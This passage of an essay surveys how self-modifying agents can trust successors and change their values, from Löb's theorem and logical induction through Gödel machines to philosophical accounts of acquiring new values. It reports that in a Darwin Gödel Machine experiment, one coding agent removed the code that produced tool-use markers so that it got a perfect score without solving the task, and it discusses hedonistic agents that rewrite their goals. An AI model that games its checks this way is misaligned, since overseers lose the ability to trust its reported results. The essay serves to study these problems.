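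Turing and Feferman studied this sequence of theories, in which T(4) is T(3) plus Con(T(3)), the statement that T(3) is consistent. A logician who trusts T(3) has a reason to accept Con(T(3)) and move on to T(4). But an agent that uses T(3) cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in T(4), because it would have to prove in T(3) that T(4) is consistent. Since T(4) contains T(3), this would also prove that T(3) is consistent, and a consistent T(3) cannot prove that. The logician's trust in T(3) is not a proof in T(3), and the agent may act only on such proofs, so it must reject the extension that seems least arbitrary to logicians.

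If the designers let the agent add consistency statements by a fixed rule, T and the rule would together amount to a larger theory, and the agent would face the same obstacle with that theory.

### Approving a successor with the same theory

*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, avoids the obstacle by changing what the agent has to prove. A program has to answer two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The designers want every program in the chain to accept the chocolate.

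The post first defines a program as good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting from it accepts the chocolate. The program accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is good. By Löb's theorem, it cannot prove that it is good itself, so it rejects an exact copy of itself. The post then redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in this same sense. The program can easily prove that it meets the new definition, because it accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor meets it too.

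The new definition does not state that later programs will accept the chocolate. People who trust the theory can infer this, but the program cannot. The program still rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts other programs after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. The post calls the method brittle.

Benja Fallenstein's solution, called parametric polymorphism, also allows an agent to approve a successor that uses the same theory as the agent. In a simple version, we extend the language of T with a constant κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. For each formula φ, we add the axiom "if this theory proves φ(κ), and κ is not 0, then φ(κ−1)".

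If T is sound, the new axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they require nothing. When κ is 1, they require that whatever the theory proves about κ be true of 0, and it is, because all the axioms hold when κ is 0. The same argument works for 2, then 3, and so on. The theory proves that if κ is not 0, the theory is consistent. It cannot prove that κ is not 0, so this does not violate the second incompleteness theorem.

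The agent now acts when it can prove that the tank will not overflow during the next κ days. Its successor takes over tomorrow and will act only on a proof of the same kind. The new axiom lets the agent infer that the tank will be safe for κ−1 days from tomorrow. If the tank is also safe today, it is safe for all κ days, so the agent can approve the successor.

The agent never proves that the tank will be safe forever. We can see that it will be, because the argument works for every number, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion in its own theory. The method also requires a goal that we can divide into stages, and it does not help an agent approve a successor with stronger axioms.

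Weaver instead changes the condition under which the agent may act, by adding a predicate "assertible" to the theory. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. From a sentence A we may infer that A is assertible, but we may not assume in general that if A is assertible, then A. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and so is the statement of its own consistency. So if we let an agent act when it proves "'b is safe' is assertible", it can rely on its successor's proofs without checking them.

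Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetical theory is sound, the new system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But the system must do without the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, because with it the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible. The agent also acts on statements that it has proved assertible but has not proved.

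All these designs let an agent work with successors like itself. But they are safe only if the theory is sound, and the designers still have to judge whether it is.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

People rarely demand a proof before they trust someone, and an agent could also settle for a high probability that its successor is trustworthy. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can still run into paradoxes.

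Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the agent's probability for L is less than one half". Suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for L is less than one half, it is certain of L, so the probability is 1. If its probability is one half or more, it is certain that L is false, so the probability is 0. Both cases are contradictory.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoided this problem in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They require the agent to know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. Its probability for L is then exactly one half, but it cannot tell whether the probability is one half or very slightly less. They proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists for all the sentences of a suitable language, but it cannot be computed. To trust a successor,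 an agent must also believe that the successor's probabilities are accurate, and knowing which probabilities it assigns does not tell an agent that even its own are accurate.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for practical use. It treats the probabilities as market prices, which must be good enough that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. In the long run, the method comes to trust its later probabilities, in the sense that if it learns it will later assign a statement a probability of 70%, it assigns about 70% now.

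Suppose a logical inductor starts from the axioms of PA. In the long run, its probability for Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1. But over time it becomes almost certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to a million symbols, then a billion, and so on, with the bound growing at any computable rate we choose. This confidence is weaker than adding Con(PA) as an axiom, but the inductor reaches it without a reflection principle.

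These guarantees hold only in the limit. They give no useful bound on when the probabilities become reliable, and the early ones can be almost anything. An agent deciding today whether to build a successor needs to know more than that its judgment will eventually be good.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask instead when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to change how that later self will act. Many familiar decision rules fail this test. For example, suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly will toss a coin. On heads, she will ask the agent for $10. On tails, she will give it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the agent wants to be one that would pay. But after heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. If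 it can foresee this, it has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, where the agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning which situation it is in. Their main theorem states that, on certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Roughly, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a modification would force the agent's later self to take a certain action. It is worth exactly as much as not modifying anything and having the later self choose that action anyway.
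2. That action cannot be worth more than the best action open to the later self.
3. The agent expects its later self to do at least as well as the best action.
4. So the modification is worth no more than leaving the later self alone.

The agent only needs to predict which rule its later self will use to decide, not what it will do. This improves on proof-based agents, but step 3 assumes a lot. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also assume that each modification changes only one decision, and that nothing rewards or punishes the agent merely for modifying itself.

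Another assumption is that the agent can coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it could do better by rewriting itself to press green.

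*Communication & Trust*, a follow-up paper, drops the separate category of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* calls this an incremental improvement. Demski and colleagues hope to combine their results with logical induction but have not found a satisfactory way to do so.

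In all these theorems, the agent and its later self have the same utility function. An agent that meets the assumptions has no incentive to change how it makes decisions, so the theorems describe how an agent could stay the same but not how it could improve its values.

### The Gödel machine and its descendants

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program while it searches for proofs from axioms about its hardware, its software, its environment and its utility function. It switches to a new program only when it proves that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. It can replace its proof searcher too, but it evaluates every change by the utility function it already has.

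*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof-based agent must start with arbitrary assumptions about how probable various environments are. A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, so the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates. This is a serious objection to the idea that proofs would make such an agent safe in practice, though a proof can still rule out mistakes in the agent's own code.

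Demanding proofs also makes the machine very cautious. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that a program that accepts only changes backed by proofs in a fixed sound system will miss infinitely many real improvements. They score a program 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A computer could list every improvement provable in such a system, but not every real one, because some old programs score 0 only by running forever.

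More recent systems test changes instead of proving that they help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent, a language model with software tools. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds that version to the archive if it still works.

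After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from changes to the code around the language model, such as better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted solutions. The model was unchanged.

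In another experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The scoring program checked the agents' records for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, without solving the problem. A machine that required proof that a change would raise this score could have made the same change, since the score did go up. Requiring proof prevents mistakes about whether a change raises the score, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen score.

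Moser and colleagues prove that, in any such system, if programs may run for any length of time, no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses the same kind of self-checking program as the proof of Rice's theorem. The limit still holds if the check can make random choices but must be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. It also holds if the check only has to pick some improvement from a list of proposals, instead of giving a verdict on each one.

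The limit disappears if we test a finite number of proposals and give each program a fixed amount of time. But then the check measures success within the time limit, which may not be what we wanted. Moser and colleagues show how the test score can rise over several rounds while the program solves fewer tasks. In a small version of their example, a program solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the time limit, so its test score is 0. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. Its test score rises to 1, but it now solves only nine tasks. Each later version solves one more task quickly and stops solving another, so every change passes the test but makes the program worse. After five rounds, the test score is 5, and the program solves only five tasks, all quickly.

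The designers can detect this by occasionally testing with a longer time limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend. To do so, the designers must be able to distinguish the goal from their everyday test.

### Agents that can change their goals

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its code but not the tasks used to judge it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system that Zhang and colleagues also discuss, changes the evaluators along with the agents. This raises the question of what makes one evaluator better than another and, more generally, how an agent should judge a change to its own goal.

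Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter studied this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They compare three ways in which an agent that can rewrite its utility function might evaluate the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have at that time. The tank controller could then replace its goal with a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score, and let the tank overflow.
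- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if rewriting itself would not affect its later choices. It sees no harm in changing its goal, so it might do so by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that its later self will act on the new one. It therefore avoids any change that would lead to worse results by its present standard.

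Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. It might rewrite its utility function in a way that leaves its later choices equally good, but it has no reason to adopt a goal that conflicts with the old one. The proof gives precise conditions for the goal-content integrity that Bostrom expected. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because the agents in this model can calculate the expected result of every plan.

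Their utility functions are also complete, so the present goal determines how good or bad any change would be. Everitt and colleagues do not consider agents with gaps in their preferences. Their realistic standard would prevent the collector who cannot compare the egg with the album from adopting a goal that ranked the egg above the egg with a dollar, but it would not help her decide where to rank the album.

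Everitt and colleagues also assume that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its utility function. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström drop this assumption in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) and consider an agent whose utility function others can at least partly observe. Such an agent may do better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail if it changes its goal. For example, suppose a blackmailer threatens to flood a forest unless the tank controller pays her. If she could see that the controller did not care about the forest, she would have nothing to gain from the threat. A controller that does care might therefore protect the forest best by ceasing to care about it.

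Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that agents in highly competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever utility functions they started with. This would contradict a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence hardly restricts what its final goals could be. They add that this convergence would not make such agents safer for people.

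These changes could produce real new goals. An agent that comes to value keeping its promises for its own sake will keep them even when this no longer serves its original goal. The agent had a reason to make the change, but that reason depended on how others would treat it. If they had rewarded agents for valuing revenge, the same reasoning would have led it to value revenge. Adding Con(T) to a trusted theory T is different, because the reason for adding it comes from the truth of T's axioms, not from any reward for believing it.

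## People who acquire new values

People sometimes come to care about something for its own sake even though nobody rewards them for it. A student who gets little out of classical music signs up for a music appreciation class, struggles through long symphonies, and years later arranges her life around concerts. The problem of self-creation is that a new value either follows from old ones or is not the person's own doing. The student avoids this problem if she made the change herself and had a reason to. Callard thinks people do this by gradually learning a value that they at first only glimpse. Other philosophers hold that a person's true values are the ones she would have after reflecting under ideal conditions.

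### Approving of a value, or training oneself to have it

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes valuing something from believing it is valuable. Callard believes opera is valuable, but her mother values it and travels to Bayreuth at great expense to hear it. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that a person who values something believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as a source of reasons to act, and feels that these responses are appropriate. A student who is coming to value something begins with little more than the belief that it is good.

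Callard rejects two accounts of how the student could acquire the rest. In the first, self-endorsement, a person approves or disapproves of some part of herself, as when a drug addict rejects his own craving. The student can judge herself only by the values she already has. Suppose she values curiosity and friendship, and concludes that someone with those values ought to love music too. The music still bores her. As Callard points out, judging that one ought to feel something does not even tend to produce the feeling.

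In the second account, self-cultivation, the person acts on her conclusion. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, Callard decided that a good guest would eat the meat they served, so she gave up vegetarianism and tried to learn to enjoy meat. The student might likewise train herself to enjoy concerts because she has a musical friend. But then she knows in advance what she will gain, because her new enjoyment serves a friendship she already values. If none of her old values gives her a reason to enjoy music, she is training herself on a whim.

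The philosopher Joseph Raz compares embracing a goal to making a promise, which creates a duty that did not exist before. Callard replies that the same dilemma arises when we ask why the person made the promise. She accepts that an earlier self sometimes has authority over a later one. For example, a smoker who resolves in a calm moment to quit is a better judge than the same smoker during a craving. But the student is a worse judge of music before the class than after it.

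### Letting the later self set the standard

Callard therefore reverses the relation between the two selves. The dilemma has two requirements. The values of one self must depend on those of the other, and the later self must have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's. These requirements conflict only if we assume that the earlier self sets the standard. In what Callard calls aspiration, the earlier self tries to live up to the later one.

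The student acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which has one side she can grasp now and another she will fully grasp only later. She may have promised herself a chocolate bar for finishing an opera, but the chocolate does not explain why she chose opera. The rest of her reason is the value of the music, which she so far understands only faintly.

Someone learning to appreciate music pinches herself to stay awake during a concert. People who love music don't need to do this, so the pinching is not itself a way of appreciating music. It makes sense as a step towards listening without pinching, and we judge whether it was a good step by the standards of someone who can do that.

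The student's present beliefs and desires cause what she does, and her later self only supplies the standard for assessing them, so the future does not cause the past. Callard compares people to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. They can never step off it, but they can gradually turn a rowboat into a much larger ship.

Aspiration also differs from filling in the details of a vague plan. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can explain why she is finishing her work early, even if she has not chosen the entertainment, but the student cannot fully explain why she bought a bus pass to get to her class. She also needs her teachers to help her acquire their understanding, whereas a patient can leave medical knowledge to the doctor.

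### Does the value have to be there already?

In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) objects that Callard's student seems to respect music from a distance but never to want to listen to it. Callard says at first that the student partly grasps music's value, but in Wolfson's view, Callard then treats this partial grasp as ignorance and so needs a new kind of reason to explain why an ignorant person would act. Wolfson thinks an ordinary explanation is enough. The student has heard some music, found something in it, and wants more.

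This better describes most people who take up music, and it may still avoid the dilemma. Enjoying a few melodies gives the student a reason to keep listening, but her enjoyment does not already contain a love of Beethoven's late quartets.

A sceptic could answer that she valued pleasure all along and has merely found a new source of it. Ammann (2023) discusses this objection in *1. Premise one*, along with the related idea that adult values are already present in children in a hidden form. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to support a strong state that keeps the peace. Saying afterwards that the adult's value was there from the start would not have helped us predict it. Ammann therefore counts a change of values as genuine only if the person could have developed differently.

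That is a reasonable test of whether a value is new, but it makes it harder to show that the value is not arbitrary. If the student could as easily have come to love jazz, her early enjoyment of melodies does not explain why she came to love Beethoven instead. Her later self does not explain it either, because she had more than one possible later self. She would be glad of the path she took whether she came to love jazz or Beethoven, and a compulsive gambler might also be glad of the path that led to gambling.

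Callard sets such cases aside by assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. She also holds that we can distinguish aspiration from self-cultivation only among changes for the better. But then a change must be better because of something other than the later self's approval.

Callard considers the obvious proposal that the student is guided by the value of the music, which existed before she could appreciate it. Callard replies that we would still need to mention the later self, because we can recognise the student's pinching as a response to music only by seeing what it is meant to develop into. Callard's reply explains how we make sense of the student's behaviour, but not why loving music is an improvement. To explain that, her account seems to need a value that already exists for the student to learn. This value need not be independent of all human beings. It may be enough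 that many people already love this music and can help the student hear what they hear.

An artificial agent with a complete utility function could not aspire in Callard's sense. If it judges every change by its present function, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does, it will not adopt a conflicting goal in the hope of seeing its value later. Designers could instead make the agent uncertain about its goal and have it learn from people, much as the student relies on her teachers. But if the agent is only finding out what a fixed goal requires, its learning is closer to self-cultivation than to aspiration. The agent would also have no one to learn from if nobody holds the new value yet.

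Ammann argues that any agent with limited knowledge must sometimes change its values, because it will meet situations it has no attitude towards. This may be true of people, but Bostrom's sand-counting agent can assess almost any new situation by asking how many grains it will get to count. It needs a new attitude only if it can no longer tell whether something is a grain.

### Reflective equilibrium

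The student might not need teachers if she could work out what to value by thinking carefully. The best-known method for doing so is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It works as follows:

1. Start with judgments made with confidence, in calm and well-informed circumstances, and with nothing to gain from the answer.
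2. Look for general principles that fit these judgments and explain them.
3. Where they conflict, revise either the judgment or the principle, taking account of the arguments for each and of other things you believe.
4. Continue until your judgments and principles agree.

Suppose the student judges that it is worth learning a difficult piece that nobody, including her, will ever enjoy hearing. She also accepts the principle that an activity is worth only the pleasure it gives. She can make her views consistent by giving up either the judgment or the principle.

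Rawls acknowledged that even one person may not have a unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. Lindenbaum's method of completing a theory can also give different results depending on the order in which sentences are considered, but it never removes an axiom. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, a person can revise any judgment or principle. The philosopher Michael DePaul defends a version in which she may undergo something like a religious conversion and abandon most of her initial views. So the method allows entirely new values, but it doesn't determine which ones the student should adopt.

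Some effects of order are clearly errors. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the cases' order and wording. Neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that people who know about this bias can correct for it. That seems right when people themselves regard the influence as irrelevant. It is less clear that the student makes a mistake if she loves Bach more because she heard him before jazz.

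An agent could use reflective equilibrium to revise its goals, but only if it starts with enough judgments for some to conflict. The sand-counting agent has one principle, that more counted sand is better, and all its judgments agree with it, so it is already in equilibrium. Critics raise a similar objection to the method when people use it, since someone firmly convinced that random killing is a duty might keep that conviction throughout.

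### Coherent extrapolated volition

A more ambitious view is that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after ideal reflection. This explains how people can be wrong about what they value, without assuming that values exist independently of them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so in a sense he already wants box B.

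Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI system should extend this reasoning to humanity as a whole. It should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It should then act where their wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and describes three ways in which a prediction of this kind can be unreliable. Applied to the student, they are:

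- **Spread**: she might come to love Bach or jazz, and we cannot predict which.
- **Muddle**: she would resent it if we took her to a concert, and also if we left her at home.
- **Distance**: it would be hard to explain her later love of music to her present self.

When people's future wishes are unpredictable, the system should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. Yudkowsky also suggests that it should need less evidence to prevent something than to promote it. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, the system would have good reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but poor reason to fill our lives with them. Later in the essay, he treats such rules about influence as extras that people could choose to add.

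Yudkowsky was looking for a goal that an AI system would preserve but still let people correct, unlike a constant utility function, which it would protect from any change. Under his proposal, the agent can change what it pursues whenever its prediction of people's wishes changes. This would be very useful if it worked, but the agent would only be learning what its instructions require, and any new values would come from people.

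The method for predicting people's wishes can also be revised. The programmers supply a first version. The system uses it to predict which method people would prefer, and may then replace the first version entirely. Yudkowsky admits that different satisfactory first versions might lead to different final methods, each of which would select itself if used to choose a method. They might also all lead to roughly the same one.

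### When different reflections end in different values

If different paths of reflection do not lead a person to the same values, the view that ideal reflection determines her values faces a problem. A music student with unlimited time, who will eventually hear all the music ever recorded, could begin with Bach or with Charlie Parker. Her early experiences affect how she hears everything that follows, so where she begins may change what she ends up caring about. More information would not remove this difference, because she hears all the same music either way.

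Some experiences also change people in ways that are hard to classify. Suppose that a year at a strict conservatory makes nearly everyone lose their taste for popular songs. A student would call this indoctrination beforehand and education afterwards. We can compare methods for answering a factual question by how often they lead to the truth. We cannot compare methods of changing values this way if the right values are, by definition, whatever the right method produces.

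The student could choose a method using her present attitudes, but these may conflict. She wants to be open to new experiences and also loyal to the songs she grew up with. Her present opinion about methods should not always decide the matter either. If she learned that her favourite method would make her despise those songs, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

Alternatively, she could use the method she would choose after ideal reflection, but she would first need to know which kind of reflection is ideal. A method is not justified just because people approve of it after using it, since successful brainwashing can leave people grateful for it. She could use a second method to check the first, but she would need to check the second too.

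Reflection on values lacks a guarantee that logicians have when they extend axiom systems, though none of these writers makes the comparison. Different paths through the ordinal notations can lead to different theorems, but these never contradict each other if PA is sound. We have no such guarantee that the Bach lover's values and the jazz lover's will be compatible.

Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, also warns that a person's reflection can end with a morality that includes nothing she cared about at the beginning. Reflection ends when she approves of her morality by its own standards and no longer wants to change it. Suppose she is trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. This difficult task becomes much easier if at any point she drops one of the two, and her remaining values are then unlikely to lead her to restore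 it. A single error can therefore end the process early, and in a long process even small early errors can greatly change the outcome.

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: making fewer errors, specifying most of the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise bad endpoints. A reader of his post suggested that moral reflection should never be allowed to simplify a morality. But another reader pointed out that someone who gives up separate moral rules for different races simplifies her morality, and this is surely progress. Other readers doubted that values should settle at all. They suggested asking what process of change we would like, since people's values have always adapted to their surroundings.

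### Accepting several endpoints, or choosing between them

One reply is to accept that reflection can end in several places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends looking for the point where two lines of reflection diverged and asking which decision made there was better. If both still seem reasonable, he concludes that the outcomes are equally justified.

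The outcomes may also have a lot in common. Whether the student comes to prefer Bach or jazz, she will probably be glad that she learned to listen attentively and did not damage her hearing. We could count only these shared values as hers, much as a theory proves exactly the sentences that all its completions share. This policy is cautious, but it leaves the choice between Bach and jazz open. The more methods of reflection we admit, the fewer values their outcomes are likely to share.

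The other reply is that the student has to choose for herself now. She can treat her possible later selves as advisers and trust some of them more than others. She may prefer a method that protects her convictions if they are firm, but if she is unsure what she values, she has less to lose from a method that is open to new values.

She may care deeply about which method she chooses, so the choice need not feel arbitrary. But the dilemma of self-creation now applies to that choice. If her present values do not favour one method, she needs some other reason to choose it, and she cannot get that reason from the procedures of reflection. A defender could say that people create some of their values simply by committing themselves. This may be true, but it means that these values do not come from anything the person valued before.

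Unlike the student, a self-modifying agent could save a copy of its present values, run the same process of reflection many times in different orders, and compare the results. If it adopted only the changes that appeared in every run, it would be less likely to lose a value just because of the order. Where the results differed, it could keep its old values or ask its designers, but it could not learn from further runs which result to prefer.

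## What a reflection principle for values would say

An agent would need counterparts for theories, proofs and truth to extend her values as logicians extend theories. She would also need a principle that she has reason to accept because she already accepts her values. Turing and Feferman did not propose such counterparts, so the ones below are new, and some fit better than others.

### Matching the parts

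Consider a steward who looks after a large estate and has two basic values, keeping promises and preventing pain. Her value system, V, corresponds to a theory as follows:

| Logic | Values |
|---|---|
| Axioms of T | The steward's two basic values |
| T proves a sentence | V endorses a verdict: she can reach it from her basic values by reasoning she accepts |
| A sentence is true | A verdict is correct, whatever it is that makes verdicts correct |
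| T is consistent | V never endorses both doing something and not doing it |
| T is sound | Every verdict that V endorses is correct |

A machine can check a proof, but the steward may be unsure whether her values support a verdict. Contradictions also do less damage in ethics than in logic. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, but someone torn between two duties does not conclude that she may do anything she likes.

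Another, less obvious difference is that Gödel's coding turns a statement about what PA proves into a statement about numbers, while a statement about what V endorses is about the steward, not about promises or pain.

### "My values do not conflict"

The counterpart of Con(T) is the statement that V never endorses both an act and its omission. True axioms cannot contradict each other, but general aims can conflict in a particular case. Suppose the steward has promised a neighbour to burn a pile of brushwood on Monday, and on Monday she finds hedgehogs nesting in it. She can't keep her promise without causing them pain. Both of her values may still be correct, but she has to weigh one against the other.

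The inference works better for final verdicts, which a steward reaches after weighing everything. Unless there are real dilemmas, in which every choice is wrong, it cannot be correct both to burn the pile and to leave it. So if she trusts her final verdicts, she has a reason to believe that they never contradict each other. If she ever reaches both verdicts, she can conclude from this belief that she has made a mistake somewhere, but not which act to choose.

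### "What my values endorse is worth pursuing"

A more promising counterpart to local reflection is the endorsement principle: for each verdict X, "if V endorses X, then X is correct". It expresses the steward's trust in her values, but what it adds depends on what makes a verdict correct.

On a simple subjectivist view, a verdict is correct for her just because her values endorse it. The principle then means "if V endorses X, then V endorses X". T already proves the corresponding sentence, "if T proves φ, then T proves φ", for every φ, so adding it as an axiom changes nothing. Reflection strengthens T only because being true is different from being provable in T.

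If something else makes a verdict correct, the endorsement principle has content, but it might be false. The steward then has to trust that her starting values are sound, and people with terrible values can adopt the same principle just as sincerely. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, discusses a fictional alien species whose morality tells them to eat children, and who reflected on that morality and kept it when they could have changed it. Repeated reflection can also fail to expose a false axiom of arithmetic, but almost every mathematician accepts the axioms of PA, and no list of values has comparable support.

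Three views of ethics avoid making the principle empty:

- **Idealising subjectivism**: a value is correct for the steward if she would still hold it after ideal reflection. The endorsement principle then predicts that her present verdicts would survive such reflection. If different ways of reflecting would lead her to different values, the prediction may have no definite answer.
- **Constructivism**: correct values are those that a suitable procedure would produce, such as an agreement between free and equal people under fair conditions. This resembles the view in constructive mathematics that a statement is true if it has a proof, though not necessarily a proof in any particular theory. Reflection on T still adds something on that view, because T's proofs are only some of the proofs there are. The steward needs to trust that her values are close to what the procedure would produce.
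- **Realism**: some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks or would agree to. This is closest to the usual view of arithmetic, and it gives the endorsement principle the most content. But a realist also has to explain how the steward came to have sound values in the first place.

A simple subjectivist needs no such trust but gains nothing from the principle. The other three can use the principle only if they already have reason to think the steward started with roughly the right values.

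### Desiring now what one expects to desire later

A third candidate relates an agent's present views to those she may hold later. The philosopher van Fraassen (1995) defends a reflection principle for beliefs, according to which a person's present confidence in something should equal the average of the confidence levels she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she thinks tonight's forecast is equally likely to make her 90% sure or 30% sure of rain tomorrow. She should then already be 60% sure.

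Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, states a matching principle for desires, which he calls Desire Reflection. If Des1(X) is how strongly a person desires X now, Des2(X) is how strongly she will desire it later, and E1 is her present expectation, the principle requires that

Des1(X) = E1(Des2(X)).

The principle allows her tastes to change. She may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. It only forbids her to want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

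Arntzenius supports the principle with an example about a drinks stand. You get orange juice there every morning unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to change the order for two days from now to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant can make 20 cents while you end up with the juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse to pay today, but he still finds it worrying to have desires that you know will switch.

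Desire Reflection seems able to add new values, since a steward who expects to love wilderness in ten years should apparently care about it already. But it can add bad values just as easily. Suppose she learns that someone will give her a pill tonight, that she cannot avoid it, and that from tomorrow it will make her want animals to suffer. Under Desire Reflection, she should want them to suffer today. She would do much better to lock the stables and give someone else the key, so that she can't hurt the animals tomorrow.

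Van Fraassen reports that most counterexamples to his principle for beliefs resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. The blog post *Desire Reflection* accordingly treats this principle and its counterpart for desires as plausible only if we exclude cases such as a knock on the head.

Arntzenius relies on the weaker principle that learning new evidence, and revising one's beliefs on it in the standard way, should never by itself produce a violation of Desire Reflection. The pill is not evidence, so this principle does not require the steward to want what she will want tomorrow. Arntzenius supports the principle by imagining a friend who started with the same beliefs and utilities as you and has since learned something he may not tell you. The friend may only advise you what to do. You should surely take his advice, and your better-informed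 later self is in the same position.

Even the weaker principle counts against evidential decision theory, according to Arntzenius. Suppose Mary can take either box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only A, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats Mary's choice as evidence about what is in the boxes, so it values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2. But Mary knows that if she could see inside box A, taking both would look $1 better whatever she saw. She can therefore already predict that looking would reverse her ranking.

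The weaker principle does not help the steward acquire new values, though. The friend is a trustworthy adviser because he has the *same* utilities as you and knows more about how to satisfy them. *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that the principle for beliefs implies the one for desires, provided nothing like a knock on the head intervenes. Roughly, if you know that a later desire will be a rational response to certain evidence, then you already have a desire of that strength conditional on that evidence. The later desire was implicit in your present ones, which puts it on the side of Callard's dilemma where a new value isn't really new.

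The weaker principle also does not distinguish the pill from a music class. A student who comes to love Beethoven has learned to hear and respond to something, which is more than revising her beliefs on new evidence. To welcome this change and reject the pill, we need a way to tell which changes are improvements, and neither version of Desire Reflection provides one.

The principle could refer to an ideal self instead of a future one. In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) states a principle called Ideal Reflection, which requires our beliefs to match what we expect an ideal version of ourselves would believe. We could adapt it so that the steward desires what she expects her ideal self would desire. Her ideal self has presumably not been drugged, but she would still have to decide what makes a version of herself ideal, and people who disagree about how to reflect on values will disagree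 about that.

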